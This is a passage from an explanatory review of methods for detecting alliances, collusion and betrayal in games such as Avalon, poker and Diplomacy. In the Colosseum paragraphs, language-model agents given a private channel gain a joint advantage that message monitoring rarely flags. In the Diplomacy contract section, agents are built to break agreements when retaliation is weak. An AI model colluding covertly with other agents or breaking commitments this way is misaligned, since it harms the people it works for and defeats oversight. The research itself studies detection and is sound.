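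Neither of the weaker versions estimates winning chances, so comparing them isolates the effect of the logical step. The comparison shows that the step helps to win games, but not how much it helps, because the published result is only a ranking. It also doesn't measure how accurate the beliefs were.

Running more rounds of CFR before each move also helped. Versions that ran 10, 30 and 100 rounds could all persist in such a population, but those that ran more rounds took over from a wider range of starting mixtures.

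### DeepRole with people

People played 2,189 games with one or more copies of DeepRole on the website ProAvalon. They could chat freely, but DeepRole neither read nor sent messages, so it could use only the proposals, votes and mission results. Serrino and colleagues compared how often the fifth player at a table won when that player was DeepRole and when it was a person. The margins are one standard error.

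| Fifth player | Overall | As Resistance | As Spy | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole, with four people | 60.0% ± 5.5 | 51.4% ± 8.2 | 67.4% ± 7.1 | 80 |
| A person, with four people | 48.1% ± 1.2 | 40.3% ± 1.5 | 59.7% ± 1.9 | 1,675 |
| DeepRole, with four DeepRoles | 46.9% ± 0.6 | 34.4% ± 0.7 | 65.6% ± 0.9 | 7,500 |
| A person, with four DeepRoles | 38.8% ± 1.3 | 25.6% ± 1.5 | 57.8% ± 2.0 | 1,451 |

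The first two rows are the most relevant to finding allies, because DeepRole had to interpret people's moves rather than those of its own copies. Its lead of 12 points is about twice the standard error. Part of the lead comes from luck, because Spies win more often and DeepRole was a Spy in 43 of its 80 games. Two of the five players are Spies, so the expected number was 32. With the usual share of Spies, its win rate would have been about 58%, and the lead about 10 points with a standard error of 6. DeepRole did better than people in each role, but neither difference is clear by itself.

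The results with four copies of DeepRole come from many more games and are much clearer. But they are easier to explain without assuming that DeepRole is good at reading people, because a fifth copy has an exact model of how the other four play, which a human player lacks.

Everyone knew which players were programs, so people may have played differently, for example by directing their arguments at the players who could read them. Even so, DeepRole did at least as well as people who saw the same moves and could also learn from the conversation.

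Researchers can also compare DeepRole's beliefs directly with the players' true roles. When it played as a Resistance member with four people, its beliefs quickly settled on the true pair of Spies in games where three missions succeeded, but often did not in games where three missions failed. Serrino and colleagues suggest that these wrong beliefs often caused the defeat, because a Resistance member who trusts a Spy will help to send that Spy on missions. But the wrong beliefs could also result from skilled play by the Spies, which both wins games and leaves a misleading record.

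DeepRole was also tested on records of games between five people, where its own play could not affect the result. It estimated who the Spies were from one Resistance member's seat. On average, its belief in the true pair still rose as the game went on, and again rose faster in games with three successful missions. This suggests that some games contain better evidence than others. It also shows that strategies learned without people can be good enough to interpret human play, which DORA's failure with strangers in Diplomacy had put in doubt. Avalon makes this easier because players have few actions to choose from, and a failed mission must have included a Spy whatever conventions the players follow.

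DeepRole's votes could be hard for people to interpret. In one game with four copies of it, a human Resistance member worked out who the Spies were and complained that a teammate kept rejecting teams without any Spies on them. The teammate was Merlin, who knew the teams were safe and voted against them to look ignorant. In another game, the human player was Merlin and openly proposed teams without Spies. The missions succeeded, but the DeepRole playing the Assassin recognised Merlin from the proposals and won. An observer who considers only who the Spies are will misread votes like those of the first Merlin, which is one reason to track all 60 deals instead of the ten pairs of Spies.

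### Exact solutions of small games

CFR gives no guarantee in Avalon, but other methods can solve the game exactly under certain conditions. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) exactly solves versions with five and six players.

An ordinary equilibrium is too weak a solution for a team, because teammates can be in one and still do better by switching together, as in Matching. Carminati and colleagues therefore first defined a solution as the best joint policy for the Good team, assuming that the Evil players know this policy and respond to it as well as they can.

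To handle the secret roles, they split every player into two: one who acts if the player is Good, and one who acts if the player is Evil. The others see only the player's name and cannot tell which of the two is acting. The Good team commits to its policy first, because if the Evil team did, the Good players could choose a passphrase that the Evil policy did not anticipate and recognise one another in the first round.

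The method then adds an imaginary trusted mediator. Good players honestly report what they know, and the mediator privately recommends an action to each player. Evil players can lie to the mediator, but only with reports a Good player could also have made, because any other report would expose them. This turns the problem into a two-player game between the mediator and a single adversary, which a computer can solve efficiently.

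A real table has no such mediator. But if more than half the players are Good and every pair can talk in private, cryptographic protocols let the players replace the mediator by exchanging messages. Avalon meets the first condition, with three Good players out of five or four out of six.

These solutions therefore depend on players talking in a way that no human group would. They establish how often the Good team can win against the strongest possible opponents, but not how likely it is that a particular person who rejected a particular team is a Spy. They also don't set a standard for silent play, since Carminati and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is computationally intractable for most hidden-role games outside the favourable cases.

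### How much comes from talk

People usually play Avalon aloud, and most recent studies of it use language models that read the conversation. We should therefore ask how much the moves contribute to the studies' results.

*CSP4SDG* comes closest to separating the two. A language model converts the record of a game into constraints, and a conventional program uses them to calculate the probability of each role. Some constraints are hard. For example, if a mission had two fail cards, at least two of its members were Evil. Others only make an assignment of roles more or less plausible. These include votes, proposals, and claims such as "I am Percival" (a Good role in larger games, who knows that Merlin is one of two players).

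In one version, a vote for a team adds 0.1 to the score of deals in which its members are Good, a vote against adds 0.2 to deals in which they are Evil, and proposing a team adds 0.5 to deals in which everyone on it is Good. Another version sets the weights by how much each item reduces uncertainty. Both versions take votes at face value, without checking whether a Spy would have voted the same way. DeepRole's update is based on that comparison.

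The researchers tested this on 21 six-player games with chat and on 12,699 games with only votes, proposals and mission results. The table shows the average probability that the method assigned to players' true roles, from the viewpoint of an ordinary Good player. The figures for the chat games exclude the few games in which a Good player lied about a role.

| Evidence | Six players, with chat | Six players, no chat | Five players, no chat |
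|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints only | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Adding claims from the chat | 0.59 | | |
| Adding votes, proposals and any voiced suspicions | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Language model without the constraints | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

In the games with chat, talk and votes together added only four points to the result from the hard constraints alone. In the five-player games without chat, adding votes and proposals made the result very slightly worse. Votes are informative, since DeepRole makes good use of them, but they probably didn't help more here because a vote is unreliable at face value when the voter may be a Spy.

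*CSP4SDG* concludes that dialogue reveals more than missions and votes can. But the chat games scored higher even with the hard constraints alone, 0.56 against 0.39, so the two collections differ in something besides dialogue. The chat games' scores are averages over every round, including the last, when an assassination can reveal roles, while the other collection's scores come from one sampled mission per game.

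The language model did worse on the chat games than random guessing, which would score 0.33. The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are far behind current ones, and later results suggest that the poor performance was partly due to the specific models used.

Saad and colleagues tested newer models on their generated games, which have no special roles. A Good player called the Investigator reads the record and the discussion after each mission, then names the suspected pair. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. The best version named exactly the right pair at the end of 18 games. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 16 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Random guessing would get about four.

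They also argue that most of the evidence came from talk. Their training examples include reasoning for the Investigator, written by a language model that had not seen the roles. This reasoning ended with the right pair in 233 of the 250 games. In the 238 games where the mission results left more than one pair possible, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with an expected 28.9% for picking at random from the remaining pairs.

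This gap may overstate what talk reveals, for three reasons. The 28.9% figure excludes votes and proposals, so some of the difference may come from moves. Another model chose between two pieces of reasoning for each round, and when both met its criteria, which happened 79% of the time, it chose the one closer to the true roles. Most importantly, language models that were given the roles wrote the whole discussion. They gave each player a tactic to follow, and many tactics, such as gaslighting or sharing evidence, were reserved for one team, so the players may reveal their team more consistently than people would.

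The moves were less informative than in a real game and would have given DeepRole little evidence about players' roles. Simple rules generated the votes, every proposal passed, and 65% passed unanimously.

Results on games between people fit this explanation. In 20 six-player games with human conversation, the version that had scored 18 out of 25 named the right pair in only seven. That is better than the two expected from random guessing, but the same model without training got four or eight, depending on the prompt. Training did improve its judgments during the game, raising its F1 score over all rounds from 0.43 to 0.58. These games are also harder because the extra player gives the Investigator ten possible pairs to consider instead of six.

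For *InMind*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing 30 six-player games in Mandarin over voice chat. One player took part in 25 games and watched the other five, writing down their own beliefs and plans after each round. The researchers then tested whether 11 language models could learn this person's way of reasoning.

The models mostly could not recognise a player from a profile. Given a profile and a new game with the names removed, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, picked the right person 24% of the time, against 17% by chance. It did better at filling in player numbers that the researchers had deleted from the notes, getting 50% right. Seeing the previous round's notes raised this only to 52%, and seven of the other models did worse with them. Models inferred roles more accurately when they could read the player's notes, but nobody at the table would have that help.

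The notes do show how a person combines moves with talk. In one game, the note-taker was player 2, the Assassin, and player 5 was the other Spy. Player 3 voted against a team that included player 2, and the mission failed. Player 3 then proposed players 1, 3, 4 and 6, which left out both Spies. From that vote and proposal alone, the Assassin wrote that player 3 might be Merlin, and decided to use the conversation to accuse player 3 of being Evil.

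Such suspicions were right more often than chance, but not reliably. Evil players tried to identify Merlin in 22 of the 30 games and succeeded in 41% of those attempts. They already knew each other, so a random choice among the four Good players would have succeeded 25% of the time.

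## Measuring who benefits whom across many games

DeepRole could compare line-ups because the rules of Avalon fix the number of Spies and their goal. An online poker site has no such list of hypotheses, since any two players may be working together, perhaps in a way that nobody has described. But it has records of millions of hands, so it can look for the effect of an alliance, which is that two players repeatedly benefit each other.

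Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, developed a method for measuring how much players benefit one another across many games. They define collusion as deliberate cooperation between players to the detriment of the others. Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, the thesis behind the paper, distinguishes collusion from cheating. Two poker players who secretly tell each other their cards are cheating, because they use information that the game does not give them. A player who re-raises whenever a partner raises, whatever cards either holds, is colluding through legal moves alone. The double raise drives the other players out, and the pair win more pots. A single re-raise does not prove collusion, so the evidence has to come from many hands.

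### The collusion table

The method needs an estimate of how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand. Mazrooei and colleagues take a fixed poker strategy and calculate what each player would win on average if everyone followed it from that point on. Every action changes these expectations, and the method credits the changes to the player who acted:

effect of k on j = sum, over all of k's actions, of (j's expected winnings after the action − j's expected winnings before it)

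In an invented example, B has just raised and all three players can expect to break even. A re-raises with a poor hand, which makes C likely to fold. The expected winnings are now −1 for A, +3 for B and −2 for C, and the method records these changes as effects of A's actions. They add up to zero because the players can only win from each other. When the dealer turns over a card, the method attributes any change in expected winnings to chance.

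Mazrooei and colleagues illustrate the result with a table for one hand. Each row shows what happened to one player, and each column shows who or what caused it.

| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The published table has +2 for C's effect on A, but the rows and columns add up only if it is +1.)

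A and B each helped the other and hurt C, and each made its own result slightly worse to do so. Anyone who looked only at the winnings would suspect C instead, because C won 30 while A and B both lost, but C won because of the cards, which were worth 45.

Mazrooei and colleagues calculate two scores for each pair of players. The *total impact* score measures how much the pair's actions benefited the pair as a whole, which is what colluders who share their winnings would try to maximise. For A and B it is the sum of the four effects they had on themselves and each other:

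−3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12

The *marginal impact* score measures favouritism, by comparing how each player treated its partner with how it treated the others at the table. A's actions were worth 8 to B and −5 to C, and B's were worth 13 to A and −7 to C:

[8 − (−5)] + [13 − (−7)] = 13 + 20 = +33

In games with more players, the method subtracts the average effect on all the other players. Of the other two pairs, A and C have a total impact of −10 and a marginal impact of −14, while B and C have a total impact of −14 and a marginal impact of −19.

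With three players, total impact also equals the harm the pair's actions did to the third player, here 5 + 7 = 12, because each player's effects add up to zero. Two good players who each win money from a beginner can therefore have a positive total impact without cooperating. Marginal impact helps with this case because good players who are not cooperating also try to win from each other.

The method still relies on an opponent model, but only of ordinary play. It doesn't need to predict what an ally would do, so it can detect forms of collusion that nobody has thought of.

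### Colluders and decoys at the poker table

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable collection of human games with known colluders, so they generated a dataset with programs. The game was a short version of Texas Hold'em for three players. Each player gets two private cards and bets, then sees three shared cards and bets again.

The programs' strategies came from counterfactual regret minimisation, the method DeepRole uses. To create colluders, the researchers changed each program's objective to its own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's. Of the weights they tried, 0.9 gave the colluders the largest advantage, an average of 53 milli-big-blinds a hand more than they would have won by playing normally against the same kind of opponent. A milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind, a compulsory bet at the start of each hand.

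Seven types of program each had a strong and a weak version. The strong versions could tell all starting hands apart, while the weak ones sorted them into only five groups. Every combination of three programs played a million hands. The table gives their average winnings in milli-big-blinds per hand.

| Program | How it plays | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluder A | Colludes with B if B is at the table, otherwise plays normally | 36.6 | −11.5 |
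| Colluder B | Colludes with A if A is at the table, otherwise plays normally | 36.1 | −11.9 |
| Defender | Defends against collusion if a colluding pair is at the table, otherwise plays normally | 32.4 | −14.7 |
| Ordinary player | Always plays normally | 32.1 | −14.8 |
| Paranoid player | Always defends against collusion | 20.1 | −16.9 |
| Accidental colluder (left) | Always plays as if colluding with the player on its left | 3.5 | −28.7 |
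| Accidental colluder (right) | Always plays as if colluding with the player on its right | −10.7 | −51.8 |

The accidental colluders were decoys that imitated weak players who happen to help a neighbour. They favoured whoever sat in the right seat, including each other.

The colluders' lead over the ordinary players looks small because each colluder's partner was present in only 12 of the 78 line-ups that included that colluder. The weak colluders lost money overall. A site that investigated only its biggest winners would miss them, and would also waste time on strong players who win honestly.

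Constant suspicion also reduced winnings. The paranoid player always used a strategy designed to lose as little as possible to two colluders. Its strong version won 20.1 milli-big-blinds a hand, more than a third less than the ordinary strong player's 32.1. Only two of the 78 pairs of opponents it could face were colluding. The defender always had correct information about whether it was facing such a pair, but it did barely better than the ordinary player because it so rarely needed to defend. Constant defence would reduce winnings less, or might even increase them, at tables where collusion was common.

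### How well the scores found the colluders

The 14 programs form 91 pairs, and two of those pairs colluded deliberately. Mazrooei and colleagues ranked all 91 pairs by each score twice, first valuing positions with the ordinary strong player's strategy and then with a medium-strength strategy that none of the 14 programs used. They then repeated the second analysis with only 100,000 hands from each line-up. The table shows each pair's rank, with its score in brackets.

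| Score | Strategy used to value positions | Strong colluders | Weak colluders | Highest accidental pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total impact | Strong | 1 (100.6) | 2 (38.6) | 3 (37.5) |
| Total impact | Medium | 1 (89.0) | 4 (30.6) | 2 (36.6) |
| Total impact | Medium, fewer hands | 1 (87.7) | 4 (31.4) | 2 (38.5) |
| Marginal impact | Strong | 2 (109.2) | 3 (45.4) | 1 (119.6) |
| Marginal impact | Medium | 2 (110.7) | 3 (41.7) | 1 (123.8) |
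| Marginal impact | Medium, fewer hands | 1 (73.0) | 3 (29.6) | 2 (39.2) |

The top four pairs always consisted of deliberate or accidental colluders, and most of the other 87 scored far lower. Total impact clearly separated the strong colluders from everyone else, but it could not separate the weak colluders from the decoys, because the scores from the full set of hands had a margin of error of about 15.

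In both full analyses, the two programs that always helped the player on their right had the highest marginal impact of any pair. They favoured each other slightly more than the strong colluders did, but gained much less from it. With the strong strategy, their total impact was 37.5, compared with 100.6 for the strong colluders. An investigator who saw both scores would have good reason to look at the strong colluders first.

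The analysis with fewer hands suggests that the method could work with realistic amounts of data, since Mazrooei and colleagues cite research showing that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. But each pair's score combined 12 line-ups, one for each possible third player, so it still used 1.2 million hands that the two had played, and few human pairs would play that many together.

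The programs also colluded in every hand they played together. If the strong pair had colluded in only one hand in 20, their total impact would have fallen from about 100 to about 5, well within the margin of error even for the full data. They would also have gained much less, so the method limits how much a pair can win by colluding before they stand out.

An observer could try the same approach in Diplomacy by using a program's value network to estimate each power's prospects. Russia's hostile support for the Austrian army entering Budapest would then count as harm to Austria. But Diplomacy orders take effect simultaneously. When England supports the French move into Burgundy, neither order would have succeeded without the other, so the observer has to decide how to divide the credit. The observer also has far fewer games to average over.

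### Looking for moves that depend on each other

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look for dependence between players' actions instead of benefit. They use *mutual information*, which measures how much an observer who knows one player's action learns about the other's:

mutual information = sum, over all pairs of actions x and y, of P(x and y) × log₂ [P(x and y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

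Suppose two players in a series of rock-paper-scissors games each choose the three actions equally often. If they choose independently, the mutual information between their actions is zero. If they always choose the same action as each other, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If they do this in half the rounds and choose independently in the rest, it is about 0.33 bits. Bonjour and colleagues report that their method detected different degrees of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that it also worked in poker.

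The method does not need a strategy for valuing positions, so it is easy to apply to a new game. But it can't show who benefits. If one player always chose the action that beats the other's, the mutual information would again be 1.58 bits, even though the two would be opponents. Players' actions can also be related because they are responding to the same public event. For example, two Avalon players may reject the same team because both noticed that it includes someone from a failed mission.

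Counting how often players choose the same action has a similar problem, since two players can match by both cooperating or by both betraying each other. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), which examines when learning algorithms come to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, gives two records in which the players match equally often, but one counts as competition and the other as collusion.

The same paper proves that collusion will never be worthwhile for the algorithms if their actions are completely uncorrelated, because cooperating benefits an algorithm only if the other tends to cooperate at the same time. But an observer who starts watching late may see no correlation between perfect partners. In Matching, a pair who have settled on right against the player who always chooses left never vary their actions, so the mutual information between those actions is zero.

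### Looking at who plays with whom

Some games are too complicated for anyone to value every position. Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, studied an online game in which 20 teams fight until one is left. Opposing teams can't talk to each other in the game, but some agree beforehand to leave each other alone and attack everyone else. The researchers had two sets of tournament records, one with 113,060 matches over three days and the other with 44,097 over two.

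They described each pair of opponents by five features:

- how close together they started
- how close their teams finished in the rankings
- whether they had also played as teammates
- how many matches they had both played in
- how many of these were consecutive

An algorithm called an isolation forest was then used to find unusual pairs. It repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value of that feature. A pair that differs greatly from the rest ends up alone after a few splits, which gives it a more abnormal score.

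The program flagged 288 pairs in the first set and 56 in the second. The game's designers examined the 20 most abnormal pairs in each set. They judged that 14 of the first 20 were probably colluding and confirmed collusion in 16 of the second 20. Two of the first 20 pairs had met in 18 matches and had also been teammates, but the designers could not confirm collusion because their teams finished at very different ranks. The program also flagged some pairs in the second set mainly because their ranks were unusually far apart, although colluders would aim to finish close together.

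These results are encouraging for a method that had no labelled examples to learn from. However, the designers judged who was colluding mainly by consecutive matches and repeated close finishes, and the program had used both features to choose the pairs. The designers and the program therefore agreed partly because they relied on the same evidence. Nobody knows how many colluders the program missed.

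Greige and colleagues also calculate that two random teams have a probability of only 0.00094 of finishing next to each other in the top ten in exactly three matches out of five. But the first set of records included more than 110,000 pairs of opponents, so if each pair had played five matches, about 100 would have done this by chance.

Social features reveal opportunities to collude more than collusion itself. Friends who like to play at the same time will look suspicious even if they fight each other honestly. Strangers who begin to cooperate during a match, as England and France might over Burgundy, will probably escape notice because they have no history together. Greige and colleagues accept this limitation because they are mainly interested in persistent colluders.

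### Testing for alliances

An observer who can choose the game can test for alliances instead of waiting for players to reveal them. *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (Xu, Ling and Fang, 2023) considers an organiser, such as an auction site, who wants to find the hidden coalitions in a group of players. Each player belongs to exactly one coalition, which may have no other members. The organiser presents a game, recommends an action to every player, and observes only whether any player would prefer a different action. The method assumes that the members of a coalition act as one player to maximise their combined payoff.

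To test players X and Y, the organiser gives them this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and recommends that both defect. X's payoff comes first.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| X defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players are strangers, both will follow the recommendation, since switching alone would lower a player's payoff from 1 to 0. If they are allies, both will switch to cooperating, which raises their combined payoff from 2 to 6.

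Testing 100 players one pair at a time would take 4,950 games. Xu and colleagues reduce this number by having one player play the same game with many others at once and adding up the payoffs. If anyone departs from the recommendation, the player has an ally in the group, and the organiser can find that ally by repeatedly halving the group. This method identifies all the coalitions among n players in at most n log₂ n + 3n games, or about 960 for 100 players. For large groups, no method that gets a single yes-or-no result from each game can do much better. With only seven players, testing all 21 pairs is simpler.

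In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) speed this up by letting the organiser see which players depart from the recommendation. In their basic test, only one player has a choice. That player can give up 1 point to give another player 2 points, and the organiser recommends against it. A player who does so anyway loses a point, but if the recipient is an ally, their coalition gains a point overall.

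Suppose there are four players, and that 1 and 4 are allies, as are 2 and 3. The organiser can find this out in two rounds:

1. Each player may pay to help any player with a lower number. Player 2 could help only player 1, and declines. Players 3 and 4 both depart from the recommendation, so each has an ally with a lower number.
2. Players 3 and 4 may now help only player 1. Player 3 declines, so its ally must be player 2. Player 4 pays, so its ally is player 1.

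With n players, the method needs at most log₂ n + 2 rounds, so 100 players need no more than eight rounds and seven players no more than four. In the example, the organiser needs the second round only because it can't see whom players 3 and 4 chose to help in the first. If it could, one round would be enough for any number of players.

The idea also works in auctions, where each bidder can have a different minimum price. Xu and colleagues offer an item at a high price to people who want it and free to people who don't. Someone with no use for the item will bid only if they can pass it on to an ally. The number of rounds then also depends on the size of the largest coalition, because only one member of each coalition needs to bid.

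In the earlier auction version, the organiser could set the minimum prices but not how much each bidder valued the items. In 100 simulations with 1,000 bidders and a random number of coalitions, the method needed about 16,000 auctions to find all the coalitions in half the runs, and about 19,500 to find them in 99%. The simulated bidders behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

A payment in these tests has an infinite likelihood ratio, because allies always pay and strangers never do. Real players are less consistent. Under the noisy-choice rule with β at 1, an ally would pay with probability 0.73 and a stranger with probability 0.27, so a payment would multiply the odds of an alliance by only 2.7. If the organiser made the cost and the benefit five times as large, a payment would multiply the odds by 148.

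Allies who recognise the test can also defeat it by turning down the point, since losing it may matter less to them than keeping their alliance secret. Xu and colleagues leave strategic responses to future work, along with mistakes, noisy observations and changing coalitions. Players who like helping strangers are another problem, because they would look like everyone's allies.

A Diplomacy player can't change the payoffs, but can sometimes create a similar test on the board. If Germany suspects that England and France are allied, it can attack a French unit that only English support could save, when England has a better use for the supporting unit. England then has to give something up to help France, like the player who gives up a point. The test is less reliable than the designed version because Germany has to estimate how much England gives up, and England may want to stop Germany from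 growing whether or not it is allied with France.

### What a high score justifies

Mazrooei and colleagues describe their method as a form of screening. It ranks pairs by suspicion, so investigators no longer have to depend on complaints from other players, but it does not decide whether any particular pair colluded. The accidental colluders used as decoys had no agreement with anyone, yet they benefited their neighbours, and the table measured this correctly. A high score shows that two players' actions fit together unusually well, but not whether the players intended this.

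The harm from a mistake depends on what the observer does next. Greige and colleagues point out that a banned player may lose an account that took years and money to build, and they would rather miss some colluders than ban an innocent player. Their program therefore only produces a list for people to check. The designers need about three minutes to confirm a clear case and longer for a doubtful one.

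Players' private messages don't always match their actions, so they don't settle the question of intent. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this with language models that worked together on tasks such as assigning software jobs. They gave two agents in each group a private channel and compared the results with those of groups that had only a public one. They calculated how much each agent could have gained by changing its own choice. A pair had an advantage if this missed gain was smaller, on average, for its members than for the other agents. Another language model rated the signs of collusion in the messages from 0 to 5.

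When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models tested, and the rating of the messages rose by at least a point in 15. When the pair had the private channel but no such instruction, the advantage rose in 11 models, but the rating rose by at least a point in only two. The increase in 11 models is weak evidence of hidden collusion, because about half the models would show some increase by chance. The private channel also let the pair communicate more, which could have helped them even if the channel had not been secret.

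Nakamura and colleagues also had to know in advance which agents to examine as a pair, whereas a collusion table can rank every pair of players. They also found the opposite mismatch, in which some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose actions that did not carry out the plan.

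## Judging whether an ally will keep faith

A player who has found an ally still has to decide how much to rely on it. Even a real alliance can end on the turn when one member would gain more by leaving, as Zijlstra may have learned when Diplodocus attacked Austria.

### Simulating the temptation to betray

To estimate England's reliability, France can put England in the position it will face next turn and calculate what betrayal would be worth:

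1. France predicts the next position, assuming that it carries out its own plan and England keeps helping.
2. It finds England's best orders that respect the alliance and its best orders that break it, and estimates England's chance of winning after each.
3. It subtracts what England would lose later, when France stopped helping and perhaps retaliated.
4. It compares the result with how England has acted under similar temptation.

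Suppose France wants to send its only unit in Brest to the German front, while England has a fleet next door in the English Channel. With Brest empty, England's chance of winning would be 16% if it kept faith and 24% if it attacked, a gain of 8 percentage points. If French retaliation would then reduce that chance by 5 points, betrayal would still leave England 3 points better off. With a unit in Brest, an attack might gain England only 1 point, so the same retaliation would leave it 4 points worse off than if it had kept faith.

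Now suppose there are two kinds of ally. An opportunist cares only about winning, while a loyal player would give up 6 points to keep faith. The noisy-choice rule, with β at 0.5 per percentage point, gives these probabilities:

| Situation | Opportunist keeps faith | Loyal player keeps faith | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brest guarded, betrayal costs 4 points | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Brest empty, betrayal gains 3 points | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

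One turn of good behaviour next to an empty Brest is therefore as informative as 12 or 13 turns next to a guarded one. If betrayal would have lost England 10 points, it would take more than 200 turns of good behaviour to match that one turn. Help that England gave when it had no reason to betray anyone is weak evidence of loyalty, even if there was a lot of it.

If France starts with no idea which kind of ally England is, its estimates for the first turn with Brest empty are:

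| England's record | Probability that England is loyal | Probability of betrayal if Brest is empty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five supports, none under temptation | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Five supports, one of them under temptation | 0.88 | 0.26 |

Suppose that moving the unit out of Brest gains France 4 points if England keeps faith and loses France 10 if England attacks. France should then move it only if the probability of betrayal is below 4/14, or about 29%. The third record puts the probability just below that threshold, and the second puts it above.

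This method's weak point is that France has to guess how tempted England felt. If England never noticed that Brest was empty, it will look loyal without having resisted any temptation. France also can't observe how much retaliation England expected.

In experiments, psychologists can control how much a player is tempted to betray another. In *Twin differences in the Minnesota Trust Game*, a player either takes $10 for each person or lets a partner decide. The partner can then give both players $20 or choose an unequal split that is worse for the first player. In one condition the unequal split pays the partner $25, and in the other the partner has no incentive to choose it. Sharing equally in the second condition is not evidence of loyalty. *Coordinated decision-making boosts altruistic motivation* describes a similar experiment in which researchers varied the partner's temptation unpredictably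 from trial to trial to measure trust at each level.

### Trust scores that count friendly moves

A simpler approach is to keep a running score of each player's behaviour. DipBlue, a Diplomacy program that can negotiate, does this (Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, 2015). Its trust score for every other player starts at 1. The score falls when a player attacks DipBlue or breaks an agreement, and rises when a player keeps an agreement or is close enough to attack but doesn't. The changes are larger for players DipBlue already trusts, so an attack by an ally lowers the score more than an attack by an enemy. DipBlue uses the scores to decide which deals to accept, and is less inclined to attack players it trusts.

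The score did not help against programs that never negotiate. Against six copies of one such program, DumbBot, a version of DipBlue without trust or negotiation finished in place 4.3 on average, where 1 is best, and the full version averaged 4.63. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the score made DipBlue more aggressive towards neighbours that had attacked it, although it did better when its enemies were distant. But each version played only 70 games, and the gap is about one standard error if final places varied as much as they would by chance.

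DipBlue got its best result alongside a program that made agreements but couldn't detect broken ones. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to DipBlue's ability to betray its partner unnoticed. When two copies of DipBlue played together, each could detect the other's betrayals and both did worse.

A bigger problem is that the score doesn't account for whether a neighbour had a good opportunity to attack. A neighbour that never attacked because DipBlue's border was strong gets the same score as one that passed up an easy capture. If the border later weakens, the score stays high until the neighbour attacks.

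Counting an ally's cooperative moves makes more sense in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma than in Diplomacy. Every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma offers the partner the same immediate gain from betrayal, so every cooperative move is some evidence of restraint. In Diplomacy, betrayal can gain an ally nothing for ten turns and then decide the game. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) examines a player of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that subtracts its partner's betrayals from the partner's cooperative moves. Once the difference reaches a threshold, the player always cooperates and only occasionally checks what the partner is doing, which saves effort.

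### Contracts and agents that break them

Kramár and colleagues gave their Diplomacy agents a way to calculate the temptation to break an agreement. They took agents trained for no-press Diplomacy and let them communicate only by making contracts about the next turn. They tried two kinds of contract.

In a peace contract, two players promise not to attack each other's units, enter each other's supply centres or help anyone else do so. An agent simulates the next turn many times with and without the contract, and proposes it if the contract raises its own estimated chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.

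The other kind of contract fixes every order that both players will give. An agent samples promising orders for itself and its partner, combines them into possible deals, and simulates the results. It scores each deal by multiplying the two players' gains over having no deal, a rule called the Nash bargaining solution. A deal that adds 3 points to each player's chance of winning scores 9, while one that adds 7 points for one player and 1 for the other scores only 7. When the agent estimates what a player would get without the deal, it allows for a better offer from somebody else. Each agent then chooses one of the contracts on offer, and two agents have a deal if they choose the same one.

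When the agents had to keep their contracts, those using exact contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and those using peace contracts won up to 1.56 times as often.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break their word. A Simple Deviator signs contracts and ignores them. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever its best orders that violate the contract have a higher estimated value than its best orders that keep it. Both did better than agents that always kept their contracts, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

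The researchers tested two defences. Binary Negotiators make no more contracts with an agent that has broken one. Sanctioning Agents also try to make the deviator lose, by choosing the orders with the highest value of:

own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

With α at 1, as in the experiments, a Sanctioning Agent would choose orders that give it an 18% chance and the deviator 15% over orders that give it 20% and the deviator 25%, because the deviator loses 10 percentage points while the agent loses only 2.

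Refusing further contracts greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. Sanctions worked better, and when most players were Sanctioning Agents, a deviator won much less often than they did.

Conditional Deviators break a contract as soon as doing so brings even a slight gain. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. The measure of ability to retaliate is the smaller of two numbers: the strongest contract partner's chance of winning, and the combined chance of everyone except that partner and the deviator. It is low if the partner is weak. It is also low if the partner dominates the remaining players, because such a partner would probably attack the deviator anyway.

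The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best against six Sanctioning Agents, with these results:

| Learned Deviator's results | Peace contracts | Exact contracts |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
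| Contracts kept, over all games | 99.8% | 99.7% |

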